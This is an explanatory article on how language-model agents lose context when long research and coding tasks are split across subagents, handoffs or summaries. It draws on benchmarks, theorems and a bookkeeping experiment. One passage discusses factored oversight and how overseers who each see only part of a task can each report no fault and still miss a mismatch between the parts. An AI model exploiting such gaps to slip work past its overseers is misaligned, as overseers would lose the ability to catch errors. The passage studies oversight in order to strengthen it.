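# Context loss when language-model agents split long research and coding tasks

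## Why long tasks are split and what each part no longer sees

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools and acts on the results. People now give agents research and programming jobs that would take a person a day or more. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Spine* that in May 2026 roughly one in four sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had submitted a request estimated to need at least eight hours of human work. A job of that size can generate more text than a model can reliably use at once, so developers split it into parts, and each part runs without some of what the others have found.

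Splitting a task can make the work faster and the individual steps more reliable, but it can also produce two pieces of code that each look sensible and fail when joined. Whether splitting helps overall depends on the task and on how much information passes between the parts. This also matters for AI safety because one family of proposals for supervising AI systems divides the checking of their work in a similar way.

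### A ten-step task

Language models process and generate text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, including the reply it is generating. *Context windows*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training.

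Suppose an online shop stores its prices in euros with decimals, and the owner asks an agent to convert the software to whole cents to avoid rounding errors. The agent (1) reads the request, (2) searches the code for everything that uses a price, (3) reads the database layout, (4) reads the bank's documentation, including a line stating that the refund service accepts only euros, (5) converts the database, (6) changes the checkout, (7) changes the refunds, (8) changes the invoices, (9) runs the tests, and (10) fixes what failed and reports back. The agent needs the line from step 4 to do step 7 correctly. If the refund code sends the bank 2000, meaning cents, a customer owed €20 receives €2,000.

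Around the model sits a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and selects what enters its context. In the simplest harness nothing ever leaves. Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, write the rule as

c_{t+1} = c_t ⊕ (r_t, k_t, x_t, o_t)

where c_t is the context at turn t, r_t the model's written response, k_t the tool it picks, x_t the input it gives that tool, o_t the tool's output, and ⊕ means appending. Under this rule the line about euros is still in the context at step 7, together with every file the agent has opened since. Ten steps fit comfortably. Over hundreds of steps the context keeps growing, in proportion to the number of steps times the average output of each.

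### Three ways of splitting

The first way is to work in parallel. An orchestrator, also called a lead agent, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subagent carries out one part in its own context window. In the shop, the orchestrator might do steps 1 to 5 itself and then give the checkout, the refunds and the invoices to three subagents at once. Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe a scheme in which a subagent starts from its instructions and the input x_t that the main agent wrote for it, and only its last response comes back. If the refund subagent is told only to "change the refund code to whole cents", it has no reason to suspect the bank's documentation. It may finish without ever opening that documentation, and the orchestrator can't tell this from a result that reads "refunds converted, tests pass".

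Harnesses differ in how narrow they make this channel. In the June 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes three that it tested. In one, the orchestrator can only create subagents, so it learns about the task's materials through their reports. In another, the lead works alongside its subagents, which can message it and each other but see only the instructions it wrote, not the original task. The third is a team of equals who all read the full task description and, when they write code, work in separate copies of the project and exchange changes. The designs with a lead depend heavily on one agent's ability to write good assignments, and there can be many to write. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, this model has coordinated hundreds of subagents in testing, or even more than a thousand.

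A second way to split a task is in sequence. One agent does steps 1 to 4, writes a note and stops; another reads the note and continues from step 5. This transfer is called a handoff. Both agents work on the same files, so the second inherits every change the first made. But it doesn't see which documents the first agent consulted, what it ruled out, or why it chose one design over another, and it usually cannot ask. If the note lists the files to change but omits the euros, the second agent lacks the same fact the refund subagent lacked, and so does a third agent, which gets only what the second wrote down. Either agent could still find the line in the bank's documentation, but only if something prompted it to look.

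The third way of splitting a task, compaction, is less obvious because one agent keeps going. When its context gets long, the harness replaces the accumulated history with a shorter summary. Anthropic's documentation recommends this as the main strategy for long conversations. The model, tools and goal stay the same, but the agent loses the detail that the summary leaves out. Xiang and colleagues describe an example from the migration of Nushell, a command-line shell, to a new version. An agent had inspected nine source files before a summary replaced that history. In its next response it reread overlapping parts of seven of them, and later it went back to seven again. The agent could recover the lost detail with extra work because the files were still there. If the summary had left out a decision that the agent had reached in its own reasoning, there would have been no file to recover it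 from.

Whoever writes the text at these boundaries also has different information each time. An orchestrator writes an assignment before anyone has looked closely at that part of the task. An agent that writes a handoff note or a summary can see the finished steps but has to guess what the remaining ones will need. In the shop example, the line about euros looks like a minor detail of somebody else's interface until step 7.

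### Why a larger window does not settle it

Larger context windows and output limits make some splits unnecessary, and many jobs now fit in one context. Anthropic's documentation lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, models from mid-2026. OpenAI's specification page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, also takes one million, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. Output limits have risen too. Kumari (2026), in *From coding to cyber defence*, reports that Google raised the limit from 64,000 tokens to one million in Gemini 4 Argon, so that the model can divide its work into fewer sessions.

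They do not make every token in the window equally usable. A model's reliability tends to fall as its context fills, an effect known as long-context degradation or context rot. One test of it is GraphWalks, which fills the window with a network of nodes that have meaningless names and long lists of links. The model must either name all nodes a given number of links away from a starting point, or name the nodes that link directly to it. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 and three other models, on a scale where 100 means no node missed and none wrongly added, were:

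| Model | Nodes at a distance, 256K tokens | Nodes at a distance, 1M tokens | Direct links, 256K tokens | Direct links, 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

Every model did worse at the longer length, and the weaker ones declined much more. But the task matters at least as much as the length. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 still found direct links almost perfectly and did much worse only on searches that take several hops. Some of that drop may be because the larger network is itself harder to search. The newest models have narrowed the gap further. NDTV Profit reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks between 256,000 and one million tokens, but it doesn't break the score down by task, so the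 result can't be compared with the table.

The same pattern appears with ordinary documents at shorter lengths. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and finds that accuracy falls by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, lost 26.5 points, while one model lost no accuracy. Much of the decline came from made-up answers. Llama 3.3 70B made up answers about things absent from the documents in 42% of cases at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000.

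An agent at work fills its context gradually, mostly with its own actions and their results, which neither test reproduces. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation using four open models and three sets of difficult search questions. As the record of a search grew longer, the models more often gave up or gave a wrong answer that they had expressed doubt about in their reasoning. This happened long before the context window of 200,000 tokens or more was full, and even on questions that the same model answered correctly in most of its other runs. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended this way. Prompting the model to continue searching, up to twice per run, barely changed the figure, to 57.8%. Among runs of similar length, those with more fruitless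 steps in the record generally ended this way more often.

That finding suggests that length may partly stand in for something else. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues this directly from 126,473 trials on five small open models with contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Adding a single statement that gave a rival value for the fact in question multiplied the loss in accuracy by 9 to 110. A measure of how much attention the model kept on the right passage explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, while length explained 2 to 8%. For the shop, a context that holds prices in euros and prices in cents would be more dangerous than one padded with unrelated text. The models tested have at most three billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so the exact figures should not be applied to larger models. But a long coding task is full of rival statements, because the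 agent keeps changing files it has already read, and each old version stays in the record.

A single long context is not necessarily a bad idea. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that a single agent passed 87.6% of the hidden tests on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which the agent must rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Its runs varied in length up to the full million tokens. This average rules out the idea that agents fail as soon as the context gets long, but it cannot show whether the longest runs went worse than the short ones.

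Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue most plainly, in *LLM-as-Code*, that a bigger window only postpones the problem. An agent that appends everything to its context will reach any fixed limit if the task is long enough, and the harness must then cut or summarise. The agent's reasoning will have got worse before that point. They present this as reasoning about the design and take the evidence of decline from earlier work. Reaching the limit is a matter of arithmetic, but better models could weaken the claim about reasoning, and to some extent already have. Cost is another reason to split. OpenAI charges twice the normal input price and one and a half times the normal output price for any GPT-6 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens. Splitting also lets several agents work at the same time, which a single agent can't do however large its window.

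Direct comparisons show that shorter contexts can help, but which method to choose is not obvious. When Xia and colleagues let Qwen3.5 hand parts of a search to subagents, its average accuracy across the three question sets rose from 54.4% to 64.9%. GLM-4.7 rose from 51.8% to 57.5% with subagents and to 60.4% with plain compaction. Both methods also led the models to search much more. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 made 57 tool calls per question with subagents, up from 22 without them. Some of the gain therefore comes from the models searching longer before giving up, which fits Xia and colleagues' view of these methods as ways to get more work out of the model.

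### Context loss

But splitting a task can also cause context loss, which means that an agent lacks information that existed elsewhere in the task and that its part required. The refund subagent has seen neither the line about euros nor the invoice templates, but only the missing line is context loss, because the subagent does not need the templates. The split is meant to keep such unneeded material away from it. The handoff cost is the reliability that a system loses because a handoff omits or distorts information that the receiving agent needs.

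Two other failures can also end with the customer receiving €2,000. An agent may have the line about euros in its assignment and still write the conversion wrongly, which is a lack of ability. Or the line may be in the agent's own context, 300,000 tokens back, and have no effect on what it writes at step 7, which is long-context degradation. To tell the three failures apart, one has to change the agent's input and run the step again. If the refund agent succeeds once someone adds the missing line to its assignment, the cause was context loss. If it already had the line and succeeds once someone removes the surrounding text, the cause was the length or clutter of its context. If it fails even with a short, complete assignment, it cannot do the job.

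The distinction matters in practice because a stronger model fixes a lack of ability but cannot deduce a fact about one particular bank that nobody passed on. One failure can also cause another. An orchestrator with a crowded context may overlook the line about euros when it writes the assignment, and its forgetting then causes context loss in the next agent. A weak orchestrator may also lack the skill to write a complete assignment.

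An experiment by Piriyakulkij and colleagues shows how much can depend on the assignment a subagent receives. They gave agents packages of instructions for long tasks and compared loading the instructions into the main agent's own context with calling a subagent that worked from them separately. The single context did as well or better for every model when the packages were written by people, who rarely specified what information the worker needed or what it should return. Subagents did better with packages that specified both and set out a procedure. Those packages came from successful runs on the same tasks, so somebody had in effect already worked out what each part would need. An orchestrator facing a new problem would not have that advantage. The subagents also used substantially more tokens in total, because the main agent had to repeat information to them that was already in its context.

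A bookkeeping experiment has directly compared the damage from handoffs with the damage from a long context.

### Factored cognition and factored oversight

The idea of splitting difficult thinking into small, separate pieces is older than today's agents. In a 2016 essay, *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a person who answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, each of whom can put smaller questions to further copies. The tree of copies was meant to represent what the person would conclude with vastly more time to think, which would give a capable AI system something better to imitate than one person's hurried answer. Ought, a non-profit research organisation founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied whether this could work and called it factored cognition, which means solving a large problem through many small tasks, each done by a worker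 who sees only a little of the whole. In one of Ought's experiments with people, programmers worked on a problem in relay, a few minutes each, using only their predecessors' notes and code. This is very nearly the second way of splitting described above.

Factored oversight applies the same idea to checking. A large program or a long research report may be too much for any one overseer to judge, especially if its maker is more capable than the overseer. The proposal is to divide the check among many limited overseers, human or model, and combine their findings. Its smallest building block, the clean-context reviewer, is already common in coding. This is a model instance that checks a piece of work without having seen how another instance arrived at it, so it inherits neither the mistaken beliefs of the first agent nor the correct ones.

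Divided oversight assumes that a hard judgement can be assembled from judgements each made with little context. This could fail in the shop example. If one overseer sees only the refund code and another sees only the bank's documentation, both may truthfully report no fault, because the fault is a mismatch in units between the two. Someone has to think to ask whether the units agree. A defender of the proposal would reply that a good division of the work includes that question, and that overseers can ask further questions as they go. A sceptic would answer that knowing which question to ask often takes the overview that the division has removed. Few experiments have tested divided oversight itself, so much of the evidence has to come from agents that split ordinary work, where a missing fact shows up as a failed test or a wrong total.

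## A ledger kept by one agent or by a chain of agents

In theory, one agent should do at least as well as any team with the same information and computing budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, derive this from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, processing data can't add information about a question. A summary of a long file may be easier to use than the file, but it can't contain more information about the answer.

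Suppose Y is the correct answer, C is everything in the single agent's context, and M is the set of messages that agents in a divided system pass to each other. The agents write M from C, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. To get from information to performance, imagine an agent that holds C. It could write the message M itself, ignore everything else, and then do exactly what the receiving agent would have done. It can therefore match any system that works from M, and it may do better by using what M leaves out.

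Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) reached a similar conclusion about decisions in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. Anchan and Sen (2026) summarise the theorem in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*: a network of agents that receives no new information from outside can't outperform one ideal decision-maker who has all the information the network has. The network loses any information about the answer that was in its history but left out of its messages.

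### Equal budgets on short questions

Tran and Kiela tested the claim on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two collections of questions that require several linked facts. From MuSiQue they kept only the questions that require four linked facts. Every system had the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The single agent could use the whole cap in one call. In the main divided system, a planner broke the question into steps, a separate call worked on each step with an equal share of the cap, and a last call put the answer together. Tran and Kiela also tested four other designs, including a debate between two agents.

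Averaged over four models and both collections, the single agent answered 41.8% of the questions correctly with a cap of 1,000 tokens, compared with 37.9% for the chain. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 38.7%. The chain did better only at the smallest cap, 100 tokens, which was too small for either system to reason usefully. Debate nearly matched the single agent at 10,000 tokens, with 42.0%, but took more computation. On FRAMES, Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens as a single agent and 4,061 in debate, and debate was still slightly less accurate.

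In one exception to the pattern, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 47.0% on MuSiQue at a cap of 5,000 tokens, while the single agent reached 41.9%. The single agent's score rose to 45.5% when Tran and Kiela asked it to weigh at least two readings of the question first. The cap was only approximate for the Gemini models, because Google treats it as a guide.

Tran and Kiela also read the models' reasoning to see where the systems differed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 MuSiQue questions, and only the chain was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the chain had written the correct answer somewhere in its reasoning but lost it before the end. Such losses would be expected from passing messages, but the single agent also lost a correct answer this way on 9 of the 72. Where the chain won, it had usually explored more widely, with about twice as many people, places and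 other entities in its reasoning.

The tasks were short: the single agent usually spent fewer than 2,000 thinking tokens, and the prompts that Tran and Kiela print contain no reference documents. Long-context degradation is unlikely in a context that small, so starting with a fresh context had almost no benefit to offset the drawbacks of the handoffs.

### An agent that uses everything it has read

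The proof compares the best that anyone could do with C and the best that anyone could do with M. Tran and Kiela state that this requires "perfect context utilization", which real models don't have. *PACE* (2026) says the result requires the same total reasoning budget on both sides and a single agent that reasons as well in a long context as in a short one. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves much the same theorem for any hierarchy of agents and calls it a "sanity check", because a hierarchy makes sense only once some limit or cost stops one agent from reading everything.

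Tran and Kiela relaxed the assumption themselves. They let Qwen3-30B reason about MuSiQue questions, damaged the reasoning text, and had the model answer from the damaged version. With 30% of the text masked or replaced by random tokens, the single agent stayed ahead of the chain. At 70%, the chain did better. But when they inserted irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to the clutter in a working agent's context, the single agent led throughout. The experiment shows that a chain can do better than a single agent, but not how long a task has to be before it does, because Tran and Kiela set the amount of damage by hand.

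On the other side, Tang and colleagues proved in 2025 that the advantage of several agents grows without limit as a task gets more steps. Anchan and Sen point out that in this proof several agents attempt every step and a selector picks out a correct attempt, without counting the extra calls. The proof also assumes that the single agent does not get worse as its context grows and that the others lose nothing in handoffs. The theorem is therefore about the value of repeated attempts, and neither side's theorem compares the damage from a long context with the damage from a handoff.

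### When a handoff pays for itself

Anchan and Sen built a model to do that weighing. Take a bookkeeping task of L transactions, one per step. The task description takes up c₀ tokens and each step adds k more, so at step t a single agent works with c₀ + kt tokens in its context. Let ε(c) be the probability that a step fails when the context holds c tokens. The model works with the log-loss

g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c))

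because probabilities of success multiply along a chain, while log-losses simply add up. For small failure rates the two numbers are nearly equal: a rate of 5% gives a log-loss of 0.051. A run with total log-loss G succeeds with probability e^(−G).

In the simplest divided system, each agent does one step and writes a note of s tokens for the next. Every agent after the first then has c₀ + s + k tokens in its context, however long the task gets, but each handoff adds a log-loss of h.

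Suppose that reliability declines steadily, so that g(c) = g₀ + λc, where λ is the extra log-loss from each token of context. At step t the single agent carries k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh agent would. Adding up the extra loss from step 2 to step L, and subtracting the cost of L − 1 handoffs, gives the advantage of splitting:

D(L) = (L − 1)(½λkL − λs − h)

In the second bracket, only ½λkL grows with the length of the task. Once it exceeds the other two terms, splitting wins. The shortest task on which that happens is

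L* = ⌊2(h + λs)/(λk)⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. (The smallest possible value is 2, since a task of one step has no handoff.)

Anchan and Sen illustrate the formula with made-up but plausible numbers: k = 400, s = 300, λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and h = 0.02. Then λk is 0.002 and λs is 0.0015, so 2(h + λs)/(λk) is 21.5 and L* is 22. With their other values, c₀ = 1,000 and g₀ = 0.002, a fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, while the single agent's failure rate rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Over 22 transactions, the single agent and the chain of one-step agents each finish without an error about 52% of the time. Over 100, the single agent does so about 0.002% of the time and the chain about 5%.

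Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, though. If each agent does m steps, the growth of its context costs about λkm/2 per step and the handoff costs h/m per step. One rises with m and the other falls. On a long task the sum is smallest at about

m* = √(2h/(λk))

which is roughly 4.5 in the example. With five transactions per agent, success at 100 transactions rises from 5% to 16%. Five-step agents also overtake the single agent much sooner. By the same formulas they are already slightly ahead at ten transactions, 85% against 84%, so the crossover at 22 applies only to agents that hand over after every step.

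A larger handoff penalty raises both numbers. At h = 0.05, one-step agents first outperform a single agent at 52 transactions, and the best chunk size is about seven. If λ is zero, so the model works as well in a long context as in a short one, handoffs only do harm and a single agent should do the whole ledger, whatever its length. Tran and Kiela reach this conclusion under their assumption.

If the decline levels off, whether a chain does better than a single agent can depend on how many steps each agent does. Anchan and Sen give an example in which a fresh context saves at most 0.163 per step and each handoff loses 0.204, so a chain that hands over after every step never does better than a single agent. But a chain whose agents do two steps each does better on every task of 28 steps or more, because each handoff reduces the loss on two steps. The length of the note also involves a trade-off.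 A longer note omits less but adds to the context of the agent that reads it, so the best length is the point at which the loss from another token equals the gain.

In the model, a run succeeds only if every step does. No later step can repair an earlier one, although coding agents routinely run tests and fix what failed. The model also treats failures as independent for a given context size. If failures cluster on a few hard tasks, a single agent will succeed more often than the model predicts.

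### Right number, missing answer line

The formulas are only as useful as the measurements of λ and h, and the measured λ depended on what counted as a failure. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 21 billion parameters, 100 arithmetic word problems of six operations each. They put digit-free prose before each problem, as if it came from earlier in the session, and sampled each problem twice at each length of prose. An instruction at the top of the prompt told the model to end with its answer on a line in a fixed format.

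| Tokens in context | Wrong number | Answer line missing |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% |

The model became less likely to follow the instruction to include an answer line, which by then was some 63,000 tokens back, but its arithmetic did not get measurably worse. At the greatest length, 51 of the 200 responses lacked the answer line, though 47 of those had the right number. A program looking for that line would have rejected all 51, although a person reading them would have accepted most.

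By the first measure, one agent should handle any task in this range, but by the stricter one, the decline begins at around 27,000 tokens. Anchan and Sen calculate that, if each step adds 400 tokens, a chain of one-step agents would then outperform a single agent from 103 steps, assuming a handoff penalty of 0.02, or from 131 steps, assuming 0.05. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, as it might with heavy tool use, these thresholds fall to 20 and 26 steps. Repeating the instruction next to the question might remove most of the problem without any handoffs, but they did not test this.

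### One hundred ledgers, kept twice

In their main experiment, Anchan and Sen used a task in which later steps depend on earlier ones, unlike the pilot, where the padding had nothing to do with the problems. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000, and the model reports the new balance after every transaction. A transaction can be a deposit, a withdrawal, a percentage fee on the current balance, or a hold that sets money aside. It can also release an earlier hold or reverse an earlier deposit or withdrawal. Releases and reversals give only the ID number of a transaction 3 to 12 steps back, so the model has to find the amount in its context or in a note. Irrelevant memo lines bring each transaction to about 400 tokens.

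Anchan and Sen ran 100 ledgers at each of three lengths, 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and gave the same ledgers to both systems. The single agent kept the whole ledger in one growing conversation. In the divided system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note of about 300 tokens. The note had to include the balance, all open holds, and the numbers and amounts of the last twelve transactions. The model was again gpt-oss-20b, limited to 512 tokens per step for reasoning and answer combined. They judged each step by whether the balance changed by the right amount, so a step was not marked wrong just because it started from a wrong balance.

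The single agent's failure rate climbed steeply:

| Tokens in context | All steps | Without fee steps | Without fee steps or calls that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 2,000 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 11.2% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| 20,000 to 25,000 | 29.4% | 22.7% | 17.4% |
| 36,000 to 45,000 | 70.7% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

The last column matters because the model reasoned at greater length as its context filled, from about 20 tokens per step to more than 150, and so hit the limit more often. A higher limit would have flattened the curve somewhat. But in the longest contexts, 60% of the steps that stayed within the limit still failed, even though the pilot had found no effect on arithmetic at that length. Length alone is therefore a poor explanation. The single agent's record fills up with old balances, including its own wrong ones, and *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is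 Not* found such rival values far more damaging than length.

To measure the effect of a handoff, Anchan and Sen took another 100 ledgers and ran the first twelve transactions once, then the next five twice, first in the same conversation and then from a note. Without the fees, 5.2% of steps failed in the conversation and 2.0% failed with notes, which averaged 183 tokens. According to the curve, the shorter contexts of the agents that started from notes should have reduced failures even more. Subtracting that expected benefit leaves a loss of 0.036 per handoff, or about a 3.5% chance of spoiling an otherwise good run. The loss was 0.077 with shorter notes, averaging 137 tokens, and 0.015 with longer ones, averaging 255.

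That order makes sense, but the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval around 0.036 runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are consistent with a handoff that does no harm and with one that does five times the estimated harm. Combined with the slope of the curve at short lengths, 0.036 gives a best chunk length of about 4.8 steps, close to the five that Anchan and Sen chose in advance. The top of the interval gives almost eleven steps, and zero gives one.

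They then used the curve and the effect of handoffs to calculate how often each system should complete a ledger with every non-fee step right and every note's balance passed on unchanged. The table compares these predictions with the actual results and also gives the share of ledgers whose final balance was exactly right, including fees.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed | Single agent, right final balance | Chain, right final balance |
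|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The chain did better than the single agent at every length and on both measures, and every prediction was within nine percentage points of the result. The chain still leads when every ledger on which either system ran out of tokens is excluded, so the token limit does not explain its lead. Extra computation does not explain the lead at 100 transactions either, since both systems generated about 10,000 tokens per ledger and the single agent read ten times as much as the chain, because it reread its whole history at every step. Tran and Kiela would probably object to the comparison at 20 transactions, however, because there the chain generated twice as many tokens as the single agent (1,611 against 806), about half of them in its notes.

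The agreement between prediction and result is weaker evidence than it looks. The curve comes from the single agent's 17,000 steps on these same ledgers, so the agent's predicted success partly restates its observed success, and only the chain's results are a real test. After all the runs were complete, Anchan and Sen also decided how to draw the curve and chose to leave out the fees.

The paper's main claim, that there is a crossover, remains untested. The model predicted the crossover at 10 transactions for five-step agents, with a plausible range of 6 to 27, but the shortest ledgers in the experiment had 20. Nobody has yet checked whether the single agent wins on ledgers of six to nine transactions, as the model predicts. The experiment does show that a chain can beat a single agent that has seen every transaction, even when each new agent in the chain gets only a short note about the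 past.

### A wrong balance passes every handoff

Anchan and Sen left out the fee steps because these failed for a different reason. A fee is a percentage of the current balance, so once the balance is wrong, later fees are usually wrong too, even if the agent calculates them correctly.

The chain shows this most clearly because its agents always worked in short contexts, yet their failure rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth. When the balance before the fee was correct, they got 5 of 91 early fees and 3 of 55 late ones wrong. When it was already wrong, they got 283 of 340 late fees wrong. So the late agents were no worse at arithmetic than the early ones, but they had usually inherited a wrong balance.

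The notes did not cause this. In the separate runs that measured the effect of handoffs, notes of the same kind carried the reported balance forward unchanged in 99 of 100 cases. An accurate note passes on a wrong balance as reliably as a right one, and the next agent has no reason to doubt it. The mistake was already in the balance when the agent wrote it down, so this is not strictly context loss, but the next agent cannot discover the error because the transactions behind the balance are not in its context. The single agent still had the transactions, but with 50 of them it finished with the right balance on only 4 of 100 ledgers.

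A fresh context thus protects an agent from the clutter of earlier work but not from the errors in it. In the shop example, if an agent misses one table and records "all prices now in cents", its successor starts from a short, clear and false premise. A later agent can catch the error by rechecking the inherited value against its source, but this repeats some of the work that the handoff saved.

### What the note had to contain

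The ledger is also an easy task for a chain of agents. Releases and reversals reach back at most twelve steps. Anchan and Sen knew what later steps would need, so their instructions required the note to list every open hold and the last twelve transactions. The agent in the shop has no list of what later steps will need, so its handoffs could cause a loss far greater than 0.036. By contrast, Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step puzzle without an error by passing on its complete state at every step.

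The new agents in the ledger also could not go back to earlier transactions, whereas coding agents can usually reopen the files. Ao and colleagues, in an October 2026 version of their paper, study planners that can return to the original records. In their example, a service centre has twelve appointments and room for eleven, and an outside provider could take one of them. An agent that has read the record for one appointment may send back a single yes or no, to report either whether a particular provider is free or whether any provider is free. Both reports are equally short and accurate, but a yes to the first question can settle the plan at once, while after a yes to the second the coordinator knows which record to open. The writer of a handoff note has the same choice, and when space is short it may be better to write that the bank has special rules for refund amounts than to copy out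 one of them.

Ao and colleagues also tested whether a second review helps, using eight such assignments. A planner working from the reports alone got five right, as did a fresh reviewer with the same reports. A fresh reviewer that could also open the records got all eight right, after an average of 2.25 further reads. The researchers calculated that the decisions made from the reports alone were already the best those reports allowed, so more thinking could not have helped. The sample is small, but it illustrates the limit in the theorem, since the agents needed new information from outside the reports to do better.

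It is uncertain how far these results carry over to leading models, because λ and h both depend on the model. The leading models of 2026 lose much less over much longer contexts than gpt-oss-20b did here. If λ in the worked example were ten times smaller and h stayed at 0.02, one-step agents would first outperform a single agent at 202 transactions instead of 22, and the best chunk would be about 14 steps instead of 4.5. Anchan and Sen expect the range in which a single agent wins to widen with each generation of models. Better models may also write better notes, which would lower h and narrow that range. Nobody has measured both λ and h for a leading model on real research or coding work.

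The case for splitting is stronger when such work divides into independent branches, as it often does. If one agent works through W branches of L steps in a single context, its extra log-loss grows with the square of W, to about ½λk(WL)². With a fresh context for each branch, the total grows only in proportion to W. Using the values from the worked example, the extra log-loss for five branches of ten steps is about 2.5 in one context and 0.5 in separate ones, plus 0.1 for five handoffs. The model gives the same result whether five agents do the work or one agent clears its context after each branch.

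## Claude's Research feature: one lead agent and parallel searchers

Web research often divides into independent branches of this kind. Claude's Research feature takes advantage of this when it searches the web and a user's own documents to answer a question. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the feature as it worked in June 2025, when a lead agent planned each investigation and several subagents searched at the same time.

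One of its examples is a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The sector has roughly 70 companies with around ten directors each, so a complete answer lists several hundred names. A single agent failed to find the answer through slow, sequential searches, but the lead agent and its subagents found it.

### From the question to the cited report

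The lead agent first planned its approach and saved the plan to a memory outside its context window. The harness cut off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, so the agent could otherwise have lost the plan during a long investigation.

The lead then created subagents, usually three to five at a time, and wrote an assignment for each. Anthropic does not say how the lead divided the companies, but an obvious way is to give each subagent a batch. The lead might list 15 companies in an assignment, ask for the current directors of each, and recommend the companies' own websites and official filings. Each subagent could run three or more searches or page visits at once. After each set of results, it assessed their quality and what was still missing, and used that to choose its next query. It might read a long filing to find ten names, but it returned only the names to the lead.

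The lead waited while the subagents searched. It could not redirect a subagent that had misunderstood its assignment, the subagents could not coordinate with each other, and one slow search could hold up the whole system. Once every subagent in the batch had reported, the lead combined their findings and decided whether to start another round, for example to search again for two companies that the subagents had not found. The lead saw little of the raw material. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the system, quotes a line from the lead's prompt that tells it to leave extensive tool calls to the subagents.

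Finally, a separate citation agent received the finished report and the documents and worked out where citations belonged, so the lead agent could write without formatting citations. The company's published example prompt for the citation agent allows it to add citations but not to change the text. If the agent found a sentence that no document supported, it could therefore only leave that sentence uncited.

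### What the 90.2% gain means

On an internal research evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2%. This appears to be a relative gain, such as a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 76%. If so, and if scores could not exceed 100%, the single agent scored at most 52.6%. Anthropic doesn't report either score or the number of questions. It says that teams did especially well on questions with many independent directions to pursue, but not how many of the test questions were like that, so the gain on an ordinary question could be much smaller.

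The comparison also does not separate the effect of splitting the work from the effect of using more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, the set of hard-to-find facts that Xia and colleagues also used, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

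Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, which can't establish how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens. With a 200,000-token window, a single agent would have needed compaction or repeated attempts to use that many. Isolating the effect of splitting the work requires a comparison in which both systems use the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela made such a comparison on short questions, and the single agent usually did better. Stronger models can't explain the 2025 result, since the subagents ran on a weaker one.

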